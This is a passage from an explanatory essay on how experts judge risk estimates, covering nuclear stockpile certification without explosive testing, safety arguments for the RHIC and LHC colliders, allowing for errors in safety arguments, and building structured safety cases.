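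The Research Council's committee was also concerned about the simulations. The laboratories mostly varied a program's inputs to see how much the output changed, which doesn't show whether the program's equations are right. The programs left out some physical effects and included others only crudely, and the computers were not powerful enough to solve the best available equations accurately. Designers could also mistake a numerical error for a gap in the physics. Only experiments can show how far a model is from reality, and the committee saw no clear way to estimate how accurate a model would be for an experiment that nobody had done.

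### Whether anyone can validate a model

Engineers commonly say they have *verified* a program when they have checked that it solves its equations correctly, and *validated* it when they have checked that the equations describe the real system well enough. In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, such as groundwater flow.

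One of their reasons is that natural systems are open, so modellers never know everything that affects them. Another is that different models can produce the same output. A prediction may come true because the model is right or because its errors cancel out. Modellers also often adjust a model until it matches past observations, which gives little assurance that it will work in new conditions. On their view, successful predictions can *confirm* a model, meaning support it to some degree, but cannot show that it is true.

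The weapons programs have had these problems. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives examples in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), which defends the current approach. He says that designers used to adjust their simulations to match individual tests, and often needed different adjustments for tests of the same family of designs. From the 1960s, simulations also made the tests appear to violate the conservation of energy. The laboratories later solved this puzzle with new theory, better simulations and experiments.

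Miller reports that today's simulations can match past test results for whole categories of warheads, often without significantly changing the adjustments. This supports the models better than matching one test at a time, because a wrong model with few adjustable numbers is unlikely to fit many different tests. But no single approach yet reproduces every past test.

Agreement with observations cannot prove a model true, as Oreskes and her co-authors argue, but the same applies to any scientific theory. An assessor can settle for evidence that the model is accurate enough for a particular use, which experiments can provide for the range of conditions they cover. A warhead is also a less open system than an aquifer, because people built it to a known design and can take one apart to inspect it. The argument is stronger when engineers use a model outside the range of their experiments, and nobody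 has exploded most of these warheads in their aged condition.

### Whether the standard of evidence has fallen

*The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Hopkins and Sharp, 2019) argues that the end of testing has lowered the standard for approving a warhead, which used to be "decisive, direct evidence of proper performance" and is becoming "absence of evidence of unacceptable performance".

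The value of the weaker standard depends on how likely the search is to find a problem if one exists. According to Sandia Lab News, technicians examine at least one weapon of each type every year at a plant in Texas. They can find corrosion or a damaged part, but Hopkins and Sharp point out that inspection cannot show how the damage would affect a nuclear explosion. The laboratories need simulations for that, and they have checked those simulations almost exclusively against tests of new devices. Small changes could also matter a great deal, because designers often had to make these warheads as small and light as possible, which left little room for defects.

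Hopkins and Sharp add that test programmes have often produced unpleasant surprises. In a JASON study, Eardley and colleagues estimated from informal conversations at the laboratories that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests (by their count), or 2 percent, had confounded the experts. One was Castle Bravo, which exploded in 1954 with much more force than predicted. The group thought this rate probably overstated the risk for today's warheads, which designers had analysed more carefully, and suggested that an outside historian make a proper count.

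The same approach would have helped with the Shuttle. JASON calculated that someone who looked only at the record of past space launches might have put the chance of failure as high as 10 percent. That would have been several times too high, but much closer than the managers' 1 in 100,000. For warheads, though, even an accurate count would measure how well experts predicted the behaviour of new devices, so it would be weak evidence of how well they can predict the effects of age.

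Miller replies that explosive tests never provided the kind of proof that critics say is now missing. There were too few tests to support statistical conclusions, and designers almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in the way the military intended to use it, so experts always had to judge how the tested device related to the real one. He also says that the laboratories can measure many effects of ageing without a nuclear explosion. They can test old high explosive directly, run smaller-scale experiments, and compare aged material with new. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that such studies found that the plutonium cores of warheads should last at least 85 to 100 years.

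Miller's point about statistics is sound for flaws that vary from one warhead to the next, since a handful of tests would reveal little about them. It is weaker for a flaw shared by every warhead of a type, which a single test might expose. Measuring the effects of age separately also brings back the problem of inferring the whole from its parts. Sandia has a centrifuge that subjects hardware to acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time, because it reacts differently when these happen together. For the nuclear explosion itself, the laboratories can combine the separate effects only in a simulation.

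Miller helped to develop the current programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But he told Congress in 1992 that accepting stricter limits on testing would be imprudent, and later changed his mind. He now considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would correct it, since they would probably succeed and might make people even more confident.

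The disagreement will matter more as designs change. The National Research Council concluded in 2009 that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test explosion if the design was sufficiently "close" to ones they had already tested, but asked them to find ways of measuring closeness. Miller's own career shows the danger of moving too far from tested designs. In 1974 he joined a group working on a bomb that used new concepts for which the available design tools were inadequate, and the bomb did not perform as expected.

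According to Miller, the programme is just starting to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones. It is also relying on simulation for other kinds of test. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, gives an example in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (ed. Roberts, 2025). Delays to a new missile held up flight tests of its warhead, the W87-1. Engineers used simulations and other experiments to keep the warhead on schedule and put off the need for full-scale flight tests by several years.

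### The order to resume testing

On October 29, 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume, but did not make clear whether he meant explosive tests. The next day Vice Admiral Richard Correll, his nominee to lead Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that he was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal's reliability, according to Breaking Defense's *US nuclear arsenal currently safe, reliable* (2025). By March 2026 Correll was in command, and Navy Times reported that he had endorsed the latest yearly certification and its finding that explosive tests were not needed. Officials were still working out how to carry out the president's order.

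When Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May that the president might have reasons other than technical need to order an explosive nuclear test, Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, agreed that the question was partly political. Williams added that the agency performs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. That number alone is weak evidence of reliability, because it does not show how many of the tests could have revealed a serious flaw.

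A nuclear explosive test would not settle doubts quickly, because the NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare one, or six to ten months for a simple test, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*. Miller argues that a test should answer a specific question about a specific weapon, which a test held mainly to send a political signal might not do. An underground experiment that NNSA (2026) announced on September 30 used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions.

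Without explosive tests, confidence in the warheads depends on laboratory equipment and on the people who interpret the results. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* that the NNSA had identified 46 investments in scientific facilities for the next 20 years, but had not fully assessed what it would need to spend on staff, equipment and materials. Defense Daily reported in October that the NNSA's federal workforce had fallen by nearly 12 percent, from 1,991 to 1,755. Those employees oversee about 59,000 contractors, including the laboratories' scientists, so the fall does not measure how many weapons designers have left. Age may be a bigger problem, since a designer who was 30 at the last explosive test is now 64.

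People who disagree about testing can still agree that outsiders should check the laboratories' work. Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, replied to Hopkins and Sharp in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability* that a return to testing was a risky path to take only if absolutely necessary. But he suggested that an independent group examine how much confidence the present methods deserve. Miller recommends a similar review, with access to the classified data, and says the last one took place in 1999.

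## Using natural evidence, and allowing for errors in the safety argument

The weapons laboratories can compare their simulations with records of more than a thousand nuclear explosions. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had no comparable record in 1999, when they were about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might destroy the Earth. A trial run was not a safe way to check, because it could cause the disaster they feared. The physicists therefore looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally.

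Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways a collision at the laboratory might cause a disaster. It might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and a collision might tip it into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or a collision might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet into the same kind of matter.

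### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles, many of them atomic nuclei, that travel through space and hit whatever is in their way. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle. If nature has produced $N$ collisions like an accelerator's without a disaster, the chance of a disaster per collision is probably not much above $1/N$. The chance that an accelerator causes a disaster by adding $n$ collisions is then at most about $n/N$.

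In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees were the first to calculate this bound for a change in the state of empty space. Jaffe and colleagues updated the calculation. They estimated that iron nuclei have collided at RHIC's energies about $10^{47}$ times in the region from which the effects could have reached Earth by now. RHIC would produce about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions in ten years, so the bound is $2 \times 10^{-36}$. Counting only collisions between gold nuclei, which are much rarer in space, raises the bound to $2 \times 10^{-26}$.

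To assess the risk from strangelets, the Brookhaven group looked at the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Over five billion years, cosmic-ray iron has hit lunar iron about $10^{28}$ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

But when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products fly onwards at close to the speed of light. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so their momenta cancel and the products may be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet should be about as fragile as a nucleus. A fast one would break up when it next hit something, while a slow one could come to rest and start absorbing nuclei. The Moon's survival might therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

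To close this gap, Dar and colleagues looked for a natural source of slow strangelets. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and any strangelet they made would drift among the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star. The strangelet would then consume the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that a RHIC collision has less than a 1 in $10^{19}$ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. At $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year, the risk of disaster is below 2 in a billion per year.

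The bound gets much weaker at higher energies, because fewer cosmic rays reach them. For ALICE, an experiment that would collide lead nuclei at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller. With a similar number of collisions a year, the same reasoning would bound the risk only at about 1 in 10,000 per year. Dar and colleagues advised improving the argument before ALICE started.

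The lunar bound also depends on which natural collisions resemble RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues gave several versions, all of which assume that a small fraction of the strangelets made on the Moon would survive:

| Lunar collisions that count as equivalent | Upper bound on disaster over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Nuclei like gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
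| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei like gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | None |

They took the first bound most seriously, because theory suggests that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies. But their case for safety did not depend on any of the bounds. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, the stable form to be negatively charged, and collisions to be able to produce it. They thought each of these conditions unlikely. One model of how particles clump together predicted one strangelet of a representative dangerous type per $10^{46}$ collisions.

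### Kent's criticisms of the bounds

*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), in which the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent played devil's advocate, listed ways the bounds could fail. If strangelets lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made at RHIC could do damage, while almost all of those made in space would decay before they reached a star. If only collisions between two gold nuclei produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

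These possibilities are far-fetched, but a bound is only as certain as its assumptions. To claim that a risk is below 2 in a million, an assessor has to believe that the chance of any assumption behind the figure being false is about that small. Ordinary research does not require such confidence, since scientists routinely dismiss ideas that have a 1 percent chance of being right.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) compared the bounds with the size of the disaster. For a population of six billion, Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in 100 million for ten years of running allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 allows for up to 60,000. The true risk could be far lower or zero, but the bound alone doesn't rule out any risk below it.

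Physicists had also misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63 percent. The first version of the Brookhaven report described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, its authors removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent found that in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

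Kent calculated that a risk of destroying the Earth would have to be no higher than about 1 in $10^{15}$ per year to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, even if we place no value on future generations. None of the strangelet bounds from the Moon or supernovae comes near that. So confidence in RHIC's safety had to come mostly from the theoretical arguments, and nobody had estimated how likely those were to be wrong.

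### Why survival is biased evidence

Suppose someone judges a parachute by asking people who have jumped with it whether it opened. Everyone who can answer will say yes, whether the parachute fails once in a million jumps or half the time. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the Earth's survival is biased evidence in the same way. In a large enough universe, some planets will escape even very frequent disasters, and all observers will live on those planets. They will find that their own planet has survived for billions of years, however dangerous the universe is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) extends the point to the Earth's record of past catastrophes. An impact that would have prevented humans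 from evolving cannot appear in that record, even if such impacts are common on similar planets.

Survival can sometimes be evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined fifty marksmen firing at a prisoner and all missing. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but he can still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. One difference between his survival and the Earth's is that he was there before they fired and could expect to die if they were trying to kill him, while nobody was waiting four billion years ago to see whether the Earth would survive. If this difference matters, our survival since the LHC started running is some evidence against a quick disaster, though not against a slow one.

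An assessor can avoid the bias by looking at objects whose destruction would not have prevented her from existing. The other planets in the solar system have lasted 4.6 billion years without turning into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This method does not work for a change in the state of empty space, because the destruction would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it reached them.

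For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. To simplify, suppose that half of all habitable planets formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half at 9 billion, and that observers take equally long to evolve on each. Suppose also that disasters of this kind strike any given region of space about once in a billion years on average. The region around a late planet has to escape disaster for an extra 4 billion years, and only $e^{-4}$, or about 1 in 55, of these regions would do so. About 98 percent of observers would then live on early planets, so it would be surprising to find oneself on a late one.

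With a more realistic distribution of planets, they concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters happen less than once in 1.1 billion years. Using the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in $10^{12}$ per year.

Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, identified a gap in the argument from that date. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. In the simplified example, early and late planets would then have to survive for equally long before observers appeared, and half of all observers would live on late planets however common the disasters were. The formation date is therefore not evidence of how common such disasters are. In their extended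 paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier version. They use evidence from other planets and old stars for disasters of this kind, and the formation date for changes in empty space. Kent also questioned the factor of 1,000, because the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions would support only a factor of 10.

### Three arguments about black holes

The black-hole scenario seemed the easiest to dismiss in 1999. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least $10^{22}$ times too weak to make a black hole. They called it "a pipe dream" to think that any accelerator in the foreseeable future might produce strong quantum effects of gravity.

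Johnson (2009) describes what happened next in *The Black Hole Case*, a legal study of the LHC dispute. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that if space has extra hidden dimensions, gravity could be strong enough at short distances for the LHC to make black holes, perhaps one every second. CERN commissioned a study, which concluded in 2003 that they would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once by giving off *Hawking radiation*, which nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, an authority on this radiation, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN still needed an argument that did not depend on evaporation.

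Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, offered three arguments, with each later one covering the case in which the earlier ones fail:

1. *Black holes would decay.* In quantum physics, an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would protect these black holes. They should last about $10^{-27}$ seconds.
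2. *If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge.* The particles that form them are charged, so the black holes would often be charged too. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have slowed down and stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are both still here. To be a new danger, the LHC's black holes would have to lose their charge without decaying. But both processes depend on similar quantum principles, so it would be odd for one to happen without the other.
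3. *If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.* Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, so its survival would show nothing. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them.

The third argument takes up most of the paper. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to grow dangerously large. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have consumed dense stars that are known to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no dangerous distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest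 possible growth in the stars, so that uncertainty about growth would count against their conclusion.

The overlap matters because some growth times are short by astronomical standards. Johnson reports that with a single extra dimension, the Earth might last only 300,000 years after the black hole formed. White dwarfs are also good evidence because their destruction would not have stopped humans from evolving.

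A more powerful machine needs a new safety analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, did one for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They considered ways black holes could form in space that earlier studies had left out, and ruled out the production of stable charged black holes.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

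Mangano said in a talk that if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes, one particular white dwarf would have had less than a 1 in $10^{40}$ chance of surviving. Such a figure is reliable only if the argument behind it contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed in *Probing the Improbable* how to allow for the possibility of such a mistake.

Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the safety argument is sound. The disaster can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it flawed, so

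$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She also thinks a disaster would be unlikely even then, and puts that chance at 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is

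$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The risk is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported figure. If the report had given 1 in $10^{40}$, the risk would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the second term. The second term dominates when the reported figure is much smaller than the chance of a mistake, but it hardly matters when a report gives a 10 percent chance of disaster. Strigini's calculation for newly certified airliners has the same form.

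Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. About 6.5 billion people were alive then, so if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths (a figure chosen only for illustration), the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of similar quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it would be overconfident to assume a chance that low without a substantial argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

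This is the most disputable step, because a flaw in an argument for safety is not itself a source of danger. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that the special assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make a collision at RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ is roughly the probability someone would give the disaster if nobody had made the safety argument. For the LHC, that is the probability that hidden dimensions exist at the right scale and that black holes form, fail to decay, lose their charge and grow quickly. A physicist could reasonably put this well below 0.15 percent, but she would be relying on theories that the safety argument also uses. If the argument fails because one of those theories is wrong, her low estimate is no longer reliable.

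### Where the flaws come from

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory ($T$), its model ($M$) and its calculations ($C$). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the other two, then

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. Kelvin worked from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat, and concluded that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin did not allow for the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown. Checking his arithmetic could not have revealed the omission. A scientist who left out radioactivity today would be making a mistake in the model, since the theory now includes it.

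The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were expert physicists who knew that lives depended on their prediction. They had an adequate theory but a bad model, which left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that reacted and greatly increased the yield. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

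To estimate how often people make mistakes in calculation, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff have a strong reason to be careful. Studies suggest that they get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations. Reviewers do not catch every mistake. An LHC magnet failed in a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked what the director of Fermilab, which built the magnet, called a "very simple balance of forces", and four engineering reviews had not caught the error.

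Suppose a safety argument has a 99.9 percent chance of resting on an adequate theory, a 99.5 percent chance of using an adequate model, and 20 calculations that are each 99.9 percent likely to be right. Then

$$P(A) = 0.999 \times 0.995 \times 0.999^{20} \approx 0.974$$

The chance of a flaw is 2.6 percent, and most of it comes from the calculations. If a second team repeated them and caught 95 percent of the mistakes, the chance would fall to 0.7 percent. Most of the remaining chance would come from the model, which the second team would have to rebuild. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake.

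Retraction rates provide a rough check on the total. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. This range could understate the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract only papers whose problems someone has noticed. It could also overstate the chance that a safety conclusion is wrong, because many mistakes don't change a paper's conclusion, and physicists examined the LHC papers more closely than most biomedical research. An assessor can use such rates to judge whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion is the more realistic starting point, but not to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

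### Objections to the formula

When a reported risk is very small, doubt about the report nearly always raises the estimate. If the reported risk is one in a billion, for example, almost any other value is higher. Extra uncertainty could lower the estimate as easily as raise it if the reported risk were 50 percent.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and the stakes would be just as high. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so the world seems just as likely to end if someone does not drop it, and the two risks cancel. This works for pencils, but someone has to judge which dangers have a plausible mechanism. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that there was a minuscule chance of the LHC making dragons that might eat people. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial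 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, answers that critics of the LHC were citing published theories on which the machine would make black holes, not relying on the tiny chance that quantum physics gives to almost anything.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the risk would be

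$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}$$

That is still 100 times the reported figure, so even serious doubt about the method removes only part of the correction.

A more troubling complaint is that people can make up the small probabilities they need. The 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster given a flawed argument was not measured. If the right figure were one in a billion, the overall risk would stay at about one in a billion, and allowing for a flawed argument would make almost no difference. There are countless detailed stories about how the world might end, most of which must be extremely improbable, and a critic can make any of them look alarming by giving it a "modest" chance of 1 in 1,000 and multiplying by billions of lives. A made-up figure can also make a risk look small. Kent describes a published interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb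 project, reportedly said that calculations had put the risk of a global catastrophe slightly below three in a million. The scientific analysis contained no such figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up.

The complaint is a good reason to reject unsupported numbers from either side, including very small ones. An assessor can ask which conditions the disaster requires and what evidence bears on each. If a strangelet disaster needs four independent conditions, each with a 1 in 100 chance, its probability is 1 in 100 million. She should also ask whether one mistake about strange matter could make several of the conditions true at once. If she cannot defend a figure to within a factor of 1,000, she should give the range and say which assumption accounts for most of its width.

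### How much a second argument helps

If a report gives two separate arguments for safety, the reader is left without support only if both fail. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is 1 in 1,000, flaws in the arguments add only one in a billion to the risk, compared with one in a million with a single argument.

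Now suppose that half of each argument's chance of failure comes from an assumption they share. The chance that both fail is then

$$0.0005 + 0.0005^2 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

The second argument has only halved the risk. A third that used the same assumption would hardly reduce it further, just as a third cooling channel would hardly make a reactor safer if the cables for every channel ran through one duct.

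The best second argument works precisely when the first fails. Giddings and Mangano's first two arguments are close to this. If physicists are wrong about the quantum principles that make black holes decay, they are probably also wrong about how black holes lose their charge. The black holes would then stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that they are harmless. The third argument depends on how matter behaves around a black hole and on observations of old stars, which have little to do with quantum decay. But Giddings and Mangano worked out all three arguments, so a shared habit of thought could have affected each one.

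The strangelet bounds complement each other less well. The Moon bound fails if every strangelet starts out at rest relative to the center of mass of the colliding nuclei, and the supernova bound fails if strangelets decay within a million years. Strangelets could have both properties, though few physicists would expect either.

### Changing arguments and interested experts

In Johnson's account of CERN's changing case, physicists stated each argument with complete confidence, dropped it when someone found a weakness, and stated the next one just as confidently. The changes show that the earlier confidence was too high, but not that the LHC was dangerous, since people often find better reasons for a true conclusion. For example, when the Brookhaven group gave its assurance about black holes in 1999, it assumed that space has only three dimensions, although other theorists had already proposed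 that extra dimensions could make gravity much stronger at short distances.

Some of the evidence that would settle the matter could come only from the experiment. The LHC might detect Hawking radiation or extra dimensions, but CERN had to make assumptions about both before it switched the machine on.

Neutral reviewers were also hard to find. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists do research there. Johnson notes that all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety in 2008 came from CERN's theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings had already arranged a visiting position at CERN. In 2010 another member, John Ellis, told Physics World that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", though he added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. A CERN official told the New Yorker that staff had instructions to say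 that the probability of disaster was zero, not that it was very small.

If reviewers would call a machine safe whatever they found, their verdict is not evidence that it is safe. Their calculations may still be evidence, because physicists elsewhere can check them. But most physicists who are able to check them have friends or future work at CERN, and the critics from outside particle physics often lacked the training to make a sound case. The chaos theorist Otto Rössler argued that a black hole might destroy the Earth within about five years, and a specialist in gravity whom CERN had consulted found his reasoning invalid. A court that had to rule on the risk would also struggle to find neutral experts.

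Kent proposed that scientists and the public agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone calculates the risk of a particular experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in it. Ord and colleagues recommend two teams, one to assess the risk as objectively as it can and one to argue that the danger is real. The teams would respond to each other over several rounds. Tegmark and Bostrom, neither of whom worked at Brookhaven, pointed out that the Earth's survival was biased evidence, but by then RHIC had been running for five years. A team assigned to argue against the safety case might have noticed the bias before the first collision.

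## Building a safety case and searching for what would defeat it

Physicists argued that the LHC was safe in a series of separate papers, so readers had to piece together the assumptions behind that conclusion. In Britain, developers of new nuclear, rail and defence systems have to set out such reasoning in a safety case before the system can enter service. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) explains that a British committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. A safety case instead requires the organisation responsible for a system to work out what could go wrong with it.

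### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about the system. *Evidence* is what people have observed or measured, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually through smaller claims called subclaims. The *context* is the version of the system, the use and the surroundings for which the claim is meant to hold. Ariane 5's guidance software, for example, failed because its context had changed.

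Developers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Rushby separates the steps that combine subclaims into a larger claim from those that connect evidence to a claim. Reviewers have to judge the two kinds of step differently because subclaims either guarantee the larger claim or don't, while evidence supports a claim only to some degree.

### A case for a shutdown system

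Imagine a small research reactor that stops when control rods drop into its core. Electromagnets hold the rods up. Three sensors measure the temperature of the coolant, and if at least two of them report 90°C, a simple program cuts the power to the magnets. Nobody can test the system in a real accident, because that would mean wrecking the reactor. The developers build their case as follows:

1. *State the claim and its context.* "The shutdown system is safe" is too vague to check. They write instead that if the coolant reaches 90°C, the rods will be fully in the core within 2 seconds. The context is this reactor, at no more than its licensed power, with version 4 of the program.
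2. *Connect the claim to safety.* They have identified six kinds of accident that the system must handle. A heat calculation shows that in each of them the fuel will stay intact if the rods are in within 2 seconds.
3. *Divide the claim.* The sensors, the program and the rods each get a share of the 2 seconds.
4. *Attach evidence to each subclaim,* with a short explanation of why it supports the subclaim.

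| Subclaim | Time allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors report 90°C | 0.5 seconds | Tests in a heated tank, slowest 0.4 seconds |
| The program cuts the power | 0.1 seconds | 5,000 simulated accidents and a mathematical analysis of the code |
| The rods drop fully into the core | 1.2 seconds | 200 drops during routine shutdowns, slowest 1.1 seconds |

The times add up to 1.8 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds to spare.

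### Checking the logic

An assessor first checks the argument, assuming the evidence is sound. Rushby's test is whether the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. Safe wheels, rudder and wings don't guarantee a safe aircraft, because the parts may interact dangerously.

The shutdown case fails this test in two places. The rods dropped in 1.1 seconds during routine shutdowns, but one of the six accidents is an earthquake that breaks a coolant pipe, and the earthquake might also bend the channels the rods fall through. The developers add a subclaim that the rods will still drop in 1.2 seconds if the channels bend as far as they would in the worst expected earthquake. They can't stage the accident, but they can test this subclaim in a full-size model of the bent channels.

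The other gap is that there may be a seventh kind of accident. Logic can't close this gap, so Rushby would have the developers add a subclaim that the list is complete and support it with evidence about the method they used to draw it up, how carefully they applied it, and how well it has worked before. Some engineers say that safety arguments are too complex and uncertain for subclaims ever to guarantee a conclusion. Rushby replies that if the steps only "strongly suggest" the next claim, any of them can hide a flaw, so he wants all the uncertainty to be in the evidence, where reviewers can weigh it.

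### Weighing the evidence

A reviewer who was already 95 percent sure that the program works may be just as sure after reading a certificate, so her final confidence doesn't show what the certificate added. Rushby recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim $C$ were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure of the strength of evidence $E$ is

$$\frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \text{not } C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

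It is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. For the claim that the program will always cut the power in time, a reviewer might make the following estimates, each of which allows for the evidence in the rows above it:

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
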